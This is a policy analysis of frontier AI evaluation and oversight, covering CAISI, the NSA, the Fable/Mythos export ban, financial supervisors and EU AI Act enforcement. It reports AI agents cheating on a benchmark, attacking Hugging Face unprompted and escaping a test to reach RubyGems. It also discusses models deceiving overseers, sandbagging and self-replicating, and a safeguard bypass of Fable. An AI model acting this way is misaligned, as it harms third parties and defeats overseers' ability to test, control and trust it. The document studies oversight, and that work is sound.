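Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or they may have meant the instruction only for American ones. They evidently didn't object to publishing any scores for American models, because CAISI included several for comparison. On the test of turning known Chrome flaws into attacks, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38% of the available marks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41%. The public lacks a CAISI report devoted to an American model, but the centre had not published one in the year before the halt either. The instruction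 probably did less to reduce the information outsiders already received than to reduce their chance of seeing results from the May agreements.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. This is consistent with NIST's list if the July assessments were the last the centre published.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also states that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press attributes this to two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The head of NIST is the centre's acting director.

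Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. UK AISI benefits from its ties to the prime minister's office, but it publishes enough of its work for outsiders to notice if its conclusions change. CAISI would be close to the president without that protection, and because the arrangement is informal, there may be no written rule on whether the White House can change a finding.

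### Whether evaluations decided the fate of Mythos and Fable

The best test of whether government evaluations matter came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, including access for its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released them three days earlier as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a small group of security partners, had fewer. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

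In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal authority plausible, although it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The department published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern.

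A test did trigger the decision, but a private company had run it. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered:

- Sacks, by then outside the government, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger version.
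- In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that the method had led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's comparison rightly measures how much the bypass would add to what attackers could already do. If the results are accurate, it added very little. But these are Anthropic's results about its own product, and no government body has published a check of them. A competent evaluator with access to the Amazon report could have run the same comparison in a few days, before the government decided anything.

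The government had evaluations to draw on. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before the ban, but that its results had little influence. Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people the president listens to, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, several business leaders and Sacks. The NSA's classified benchmark could not have played a part because, as the Brennan Center notes, there had not been time to introduce it.

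Nor did the ban serve the security agencies particularly well. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

Evaluations may have mattered more in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than the old one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards the government had found inadequate. However, Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so the tests may only have made a political decision easier to defend.

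The episode also suggests that 30 days may not be long enough. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to review one narrow bypass, build a fix and test it, with the company's flagship product offline and every reason to hurry. If a review found several problems near the end of its 30 days, there would be no time left to fix them. The Brennan Center asks what would happen then. Under the order, the developer could go ahead with the release, but after June it would have to consider that Commerce might block the release.

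On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now licenses models in practice, without a statute, public criteria or a way to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

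Both sides of the Fable dispute accepted that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic said so on the day of the ban, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark is a sound foundation for mandatory review because it would measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark would improve on June's methods, provided that officials wait for the results.

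### What a security agency adds

The NSA's main advantage is that it knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks and which weaknesses in American systems remain secret. Other evaluators can buy computers and hire security researchers, but they can't buy that knowledge. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. No civilian institute or private evaluator could run those tests on its own.

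The same work makes the NSA a customer. A presidential memorandum in June told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may not be neutral about when everyone else should have it. For instance, it might favour a long period in which only trusted partners have access, because that would prolong its own advantage.

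The NSA's secure facilities are a weaker argument for putting it in charge. In the announcement that it later took down, NIST said that CAISI's agreements already allowed testing in classified settings, that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and that experts from across the government could take part through a joint task force. A civilian institute can therefore use classified knowledge when a test requires it. Officials who favour CAISI also told Gold that it is the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding many details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

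The security agencies' claim to expertise is more credible in cybersecurity. They have practised attack and defence for decades, whereas CAISI's published cyber tests are single tasks rather than simulated networks. The NSA would be the natural choice of evaluator if the only question were how dangerous a model is as a hacking tool.

### What a secret cyber benchmark leaves out

The order calls for measuring only cyber capabilities. A model that hid its intentions from its developer, or that could copy itself to rented servers, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also had exceptional cyber capabilities. The strongest models tend to be strong at many things, so the threshold may well cover most models that are dangerous in other ways. But the NSA, which would have up to 30 days with each model, would have no instruction to look for anything except cyber capabilities.

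The NSA could add tests for deception, since the order doesn't forbid it. But such tests require hardly any secret knowledge of threats, so the agency's experience with attackers would help little.

Some secrecy about cyber tests is reasonable. OpenAI's agents cheated on ExploitGym after reading its published paper and code, and a public list of the NSA's tasks could also show attackers which weaknesses the agency worries about. But an evaluator can keep its questions private and still explain what it measured. For PortBench, a non-public software benchmark, CAISI describes the task (rewriting a program in another programming language), explains how it calculates scores and publishes each model's result with a margin of error. The NSA could publish the kinds of cyber task it uses and the rough level at which a model becomes covered. Without that information, a developer that believes the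 agency has made a mistake has little basis for challenging it, and other researchers can't check for errors.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Anthropic is in a similar position when it applies its own threshold for automated research. The NSA's conflict of interest is milder because it has no revenue at stake. But METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning and publish a disagreement, and the order gives nobody that role for the NSA.

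### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the jobs. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, private non-profit or university-run bodies that work for the government under long-term contracts, to assess models. It suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
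- Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies the order put in charge, and they have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. This division of work follows FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before an agency authorises it. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

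This is a practical way to get a second opinion on classified work without building a new institution. The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, though. A laboratory that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark is poor. The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time may be the harder constraint, because the assessors would have to share the same 30 days.

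The centres would also inherit the order's narrow focus. If the Defense Department asked them only whether a model was above the cyber threshold, they could correct the NSA's errors about hacking but would not be asked to test for deception or replication. They could run those tests if their contracts covered them, and Commerce, which still has the agreements with developers, could commission them through CAISI.

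## Sector regulators

UK AISI and CAISI can test a model but, unlike sector regulators, can't make anyone act on the result. Regulators decide which medicines go on sale and which firms may run a bank, and they can demand evidence before they decide. However, their powers mostly apply to companies that use a model, and the abilities that cut across sectors come with the model itself.

### Why regulators look at the use

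Approval works well when a product has a specific task. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification schemes for self-driving vehicles. These include what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes as effectively a driving test. Approved vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A general-purpose model has no single task on which regulators could compare it with a careful human.

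Regulators can also act against products already on sale. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because it was putting personal data in its answers without a legal basis. Data-protection authorities oversee a subject rather than an industry, but the ban shows that a regulator with a limited mandate can stop a frontier developer's best-known product.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more general argument for concentrating on use. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that links to a malicious page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails. The best defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, work where the attack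 arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

They apply this mainly to misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents and other failures. They also want outsiders to keep testing models, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. A developer has little reason to look hard for hacking ability, because it may find something it can't fix and would then have to admit. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim, since some precautions make sense at the model level and others at the product level.

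*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety assesses a system in the setting where people use it, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers issues that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

The argument from context supports letting regulators judge whether a product is safe, but it is a weak case for having them measure what the underlying model can do. Whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network depends on the model, its tools and its token budget, so the answer is the same for a bank as for a hospital.

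The Ada Lovelace Institute wants both general abilities and sector-specific uses of AI to be tested, with closer links between the two kinds of testing. In 2024 it proposed that UK AISI work with well-funded sector regulators to test AI products in particular settings, including how the products change the behaviour of the people using them. AISI and the regulators would both get legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block unsafe releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, so the government might have to charge the industry. The plan would give sector regulators a much larger role without making them responsible for testing every general ability.

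### The British policy

Britain has relied on existing regulators to oversee AI since March 2023, when a government white paper set out five broad principles, including safety and fairness, for them to apply within the powers they already had. The policy avoided the delay of creating a new regulator and left decisions with people who knew each industry. Ministers still tend to defend it when MPs call for new powers.

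The Ada Lovelace Institute has questioned whether the regulators are equipped for this. Its early review, summarised in GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*, raised concerns about gaps in coverage and about resources. Its study of lessons from other sectors also found that regulators can become less effective when they have to promote innovation or competitiveness as well as safety. That evidence came from medicines and finance, two of the sectors with the most experienced regulators.

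By July 2026 the regulators had issued little guidance on AI agents. Reed and colleagues looked at three British regulators: the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. The Information Commissioner's Office's guidance covered only AI that predated generative models, and all three regulators were still researching or consulting on autonomous systems. Companies were reluctant to build safeguards that might turn out not to satisfy their regulator.

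Some of the methods are also out of date. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that the rules for managing financial models assume a stable model that a bank can validate once and review periodically. An AI agent can behave differently from one run to the next, and its developer may update it. None of these reviews includes a count of the people at each regulator who could run a capability test, but they suggest that regulators already have a lot of work in their own sectors.

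### Where the mandates stop

Suppose a British bank buys an AI agent to investigate suspicious payments. A software company built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The FCA can question the bank and hold its senior managers personally responsible for failures. If the purchase counts as outsourcing, FCA rules also require the bank to make sure its supplier reports important changes, cooperates with the regulator, and gives it access to data and premises.

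This extends the regulator's reach to the software company, but the developer supplies that company under a separate contract. Reed and colleagues expect commercial confidentiality to limit what each company passes on, and a customer may not know what to ask for. The bank is therefore legally responsible for risks it can neither understand nor control.

A Bank of England and FCA survey suggests that many firms are in this position. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers' AI was in 53% of the systems firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most respondents (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

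The bank may also have a reason not to look too closely, because if it found that its agent was hiding mistakes, it would have to act. Reed and colleagues point out that a regulator can use the evidence from thorough monitoring against the company that collected it, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

A regulator's mandate can also cover only some of a single company's products. Ofcom investigated X, the social media platform, over illegal images made with AI. It could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users coming across such images on the platform, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

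Parliament could fix these gaps by giving every regulator access to models, but then each would repeat the same work. CAISI has about 30 staff and $15 million a year, and its published evaluations cover only some of the four abilities. Ten regulators with teams that size would need about 300 specialists and $150 million a year, and none of the teams could cover all four abilities. Their results might differ only because the teams used different token budgets. Developers would also have to give ten more organisations access to models with the safeguards off.

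Even this would leave out any ability that has no use in a regulator's sector. Banks don't buy models for their ability to copy themselves to rented servers, so that ability won't appear in a description of what the product does. The same is true in medicine and aviation, and each regulator could reasonably decide that another body should evaluate replication.

Cyber-offence is different because a criminal can use a model against a bank that has never bought any AI. Financial supervisors therefore had reason to be interested in Mythos whether or not banks were using it.

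### How financial supervisors responded to Mythos

On 1 April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that this could change quickly (Bruce, Reuters, 2026). Six days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

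The Bank brings together financial firms and public authorities in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group declared the industry "prepared" after it met on 22 April. Three weeks later, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury sounded less comfortable, warning in a joint statement that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed.

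The statement told firms to fix software flaws faster, plan for compromised suppliers, and make sure their boards understood the risk. It added no expectations to the existing rules and contained no requests for AI developers. This is understandable, since the regulators who issued it supervise banks and insurers, but it meant the financial system had to do all the adapting.

The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked which part of the system was in the lead. Bailey (2026) replied on 9 July, in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, that regulators, government and national-security authorities shared the responsibility. The Bank of England gets threat intelligence from the National Cyber Security Centre and draws on UK AISI's expertise. Bailey cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind.

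Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, relied on the same institute. Their paper, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), quotes the institute's finding that Mythos passed 68.6% of expert-level cyber tasks and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Neither the paper nor Bailey mentions a capability test by a financial authority.

The financial specialists' own contribution was to work out what the results meant for their sector:

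- Bailey warned that models could cause disruption even if no criminal used them. If they find many more flaws, banks and suppliers will have to change their software faster and more often, and hurried changes can cause outages.
- Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack. A full attempt uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. These figures don't allow for the cheaper models' lower chance of success, but they suggest that price won't deter many criminals.
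- Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, argued that supervisors should test for disruption at many firms at once, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. The Bank is also testing whether AI systems at different firms might all sell at the same time in a crisis. A supervisor that sees across the whole market is much better placed to study this than an evaluator with a single model.

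A supervisor that relies on published evaluations to learn about capabilities will also tend to be behind events. Bailey reassured the committee that the most advanced models still seemed to struggle to operate reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. Ten days later, a security alert revealed the Hugging Face attack. The Bank could hardly have known, because OpenAI's own leaders had not yet grasped what their agents were doing.

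In November the Bank announced that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank was also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. Both will test how well institutions cope with an attack, but someone else will still have to estimate how capable the attacker's model is.

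### Extending supervision to the suppliers

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should follow the risk up the supply chain, because rules that apply only to users put the duty on companies that lack the necessary knowledge. Their research received funding from Microsoft, which might itself face such duties.

British finance already has a way to do this. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The supplier must then submit annual self-assessments, test itself against difficult scenarios and take part in incident exercises. The EU has a similar system. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported that EU regulators had designated 19 companies.

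The Treasury's first four designations covered units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle and took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November, the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Google is also a frontier developer, but the regulators oversee only the services the financial system depends on.

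Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on their models. Designation would help with some problems. For example, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June, a supervisor would have wanted to know which banks relied on them and what those banks could use instead. Probably few relied on Fable, which had been out for only three days. But the regime is designed to keep services running. A model could pass every continuity test while deceiving its overseers, and a supervisor would have to interpret the rules very broadly to ask about that.

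Reed and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties with the proposal. Foreign governments may object when Britain regulates their companies. If every regulator in every country did the same, developers would face overlapping and contradictory demands. This matters less in finance, where regulators coordinate internationally, than in areas such as online content, where national rules differ widely.

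Supervisors may also lack the expertise to understand what developers tell them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis instead, because they employ most of the people who can do it. This would bring back the conflict of interest in self-assessment, unless an outside evaluator checked the work.

### Acting on someone else's result

A sector regulator can do a lot with a capability result it did not produce. The first row of the table below is based on what British financial authorities have asked firms to do or are considering. The other rows are suggestions for how a supervisor might treat the remaining abilities.

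| What an evaluator finds | What a financial supervisor could require |
|---|---|
| The model greatly speeds up cyberattacks | Faster repair of software flaws, and a way to rebuild critical systems in isolation |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Monitoring of its real decisions, with less reliance on trials before launch |
| The model hides its actions from overseers | Records that the model cannot alter, and human approval of large payments |
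| The model can copy itself to outside computers | Tight limits on its network access and on the passwords and accounts it can use |

To use an evaluator's result, a bank supervisor needs to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how certain the result is. It doesn't need to see the test questions or secret information about attackers. Banks would also have to know which model is inside the products they buy, and many apparently know little about their suppliers' systems.

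Supervisors could also pass information back to the evaluators. They learn which systems a model can reach and what firms allow it to do, although Bailey notes that they can't publish what individual firms tell them. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run software that collects anonymised data from many firms and looks for dangerous patterns. An evaluator could use those patterns to design more realistic tests.

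Aldasoro and colleagues go further and suggest encouraging the operators of payment systems and other critical infrastructure to take part in testing new models before release. A payment operator could supply a realistic copy of its own systems and the human defenders that UK AISI's simulated networks mostly lack, while the institute ran the model.

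## The European AI Office as a cross-sector regulator

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has legal power over their developers. According to the Commission, its powers include evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures from developers, and applying sanctions. By contrast, bank supervisors can influence a model only through the firms that use it, and UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

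### Models in Brussels, uses in the member states

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems with particular uses. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes education and the administration of justice. National market surveillance authorities do much of the enforcement. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

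If a European bank uses a model to decide on loans, a national authority will judge the lending system and the AI Office will oversee the underlying model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's governments approved on 29 June 2026, shifted more power to Brussels. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but enforcement of the rules for AI models began on schedule. The EU can already act against the developer of a frontier model, while a bank that uses the model in a high-risk system has at least another year to prepare.

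According to the European Parliament's summary of the amended law, the AI Office also gains sole authority over certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and the Commission must give it adequate staff, money and technical resources. In the Commission's original proposal, those systems were mainly ones whose developer had also made the underlying model. Under that proposal, the AI Office would oversee a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would still oversee a loan tool that a software company builds on the same model.

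ChatGPT also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who points out that this law doesn't regulate how developers build or train models. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

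### When a model carries systemic risk

The most demanding rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number that the model learns) per token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model was an exception.

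A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a developer knows its computing budget before it knows what the model can do. But it is a crude guide to the four abilities, because a recent model just under the threshold may be better at hacking than an older one well over it. The Commission can also designate models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, dataset size and the number of registered users.

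Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The developer is therefore responsible for routine testing. The AI Office checks the work and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

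The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply.

The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, much as they do in their voluntary frameworks. They then test the model against that level and report the results to the AI Office when they put the model on the market, but they don't need the office's approval to release it.

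Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers help with large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The table gives a judgement of how well the four cross-sector capabilities fit.

| Capability | Place in the Code | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Loss of control if the model deceives its overseers; harmful manipulation if it deceives the public on a large scale | Good, but split between two risks |
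| Replication | A possible cause of loss of control | Good |
| Situational and evaluation awareness | Not a risk of its own; an ability to consider when assessing other risks | Poor |
| Cyber-offence | A risk of its own | Good when people misuse a model, less good when the model attacks unprompted |

Evaluation awareness fits the Code worst. Recognising a test harms nobody by itself, so the Code sets no separate limit on this ability and developers have no incident to report. Signatories do have to minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. This approach is reasonable because awareness matters mainly when it makes other results unreliable, but each developer has to decide for itself how much awareness can make a test unreliable.

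Cyber offence has been harder to treat as a separate risk since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The incident involved both cyber offence and loss of control, and a developer that tests for the two risks separately could miss the combination.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can do without them if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception is more worrying for deception, because the developer has to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one and would probably rely on the same tests that a deceptive model could defeat.

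### From an alert to a fine

The AI Office can receive alerts about models from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel's remit includes systemic risks and methods of evaluation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of its members work in universities. A simple majority can issue an alert, which must identify the model's developer and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also seek information from a developer if a third of its members (20 people) agree.

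An alert lets the Commission use its powers, but it doesn't always have to wait for one. The Act sets out the main steps in separate articles:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this.
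3. Under Article 93, it asks the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Once a company's turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, whereas California can seek up to $1 million per violation.

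A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 supplies the procedural details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers, among other things, the technical means by which developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission chooses experts. Companies can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine. These are normal protections for an accused company, but they will make a contested case take much longer than the one or two weeks UK AISI planned for its standard tests.

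### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the office, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. According to Forkast, more than 30 companies received requests on two tracks: safety and security, and copyright and transparency. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

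The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Since the same questions went to many companies, the answers should help the office compare developers, which UK AISI and CAISI can do only for companies that cooperate.

The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office considered these insufficient. Euronews headlined its original report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

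The scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the two companies about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and the changes they had made since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was also looking into reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This suggests that the office is interested in problems like evaluation awareness even though the Code has no category for them.

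By early December, the only enforcement actions the Commission had made public were requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. Axel Voss, a German member of the parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

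Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and asking for documents is the natural first step. But the office has not yet publicly shown that it can test a frontier model, though UK AISI has done so without any legal powers.

One failure was in incident reporting. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required. If a developer doesn't recognise an incident as serious, or chooses not to report it, the office may hear about it only much later.

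### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Many of the models were being tested when they reached outside systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Uuk's October newsletter cites a New York Times finding that this exemption made enforcement uncertain in the case of the Hugging Face attack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He thinks using the office's powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

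The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the day of release is too late to start assessing its risks. It is less convincing for a model the developer never means to release, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

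However, the exemption doesn't settle the whole case. OpenAI confirmed that its flagship model Sol had also taken part (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic released two of the three Claude models involved in its incidents. A developer's findings from testing a model are evidence about the risks of the version it sells, so the office could ask for them even if the test itself were exempt. This argument applies only if the model is on the EU market, and the Commission would not comment on which versions were available there.

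The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind, so a court might not apply it to a model that escaped by accident.

Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, said on 9 October that existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her position would be stronger if the Commission published its legal reasoning on prototypes. Otherwise, developers may learn the limits of the exemption only when one of them challenges a fine in court.

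### Staff and contracted work

In 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* adds that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's July article put the unit at 36 people. By either figure, the unit is somewhat larger than CAISI and less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. The unit also does work that neither institute does, such as checking whether companies comply with the law and supporting proceedings against them.

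The office has had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it lacked both a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although it had recruited specialists from Google and UK AISI. It has since appointed the adviser, who supports model testing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have a combined 71 people and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027.

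The office can contract out some of the technical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. It divided the work by risk, with separate contracts for loss of control and cyber offence, and another for software to evaluate agents. These contracts could give the office its own tests, which it needs to do more than read developers' results. But €9 million is modest for work on several risks, even if the contracts last only one year.

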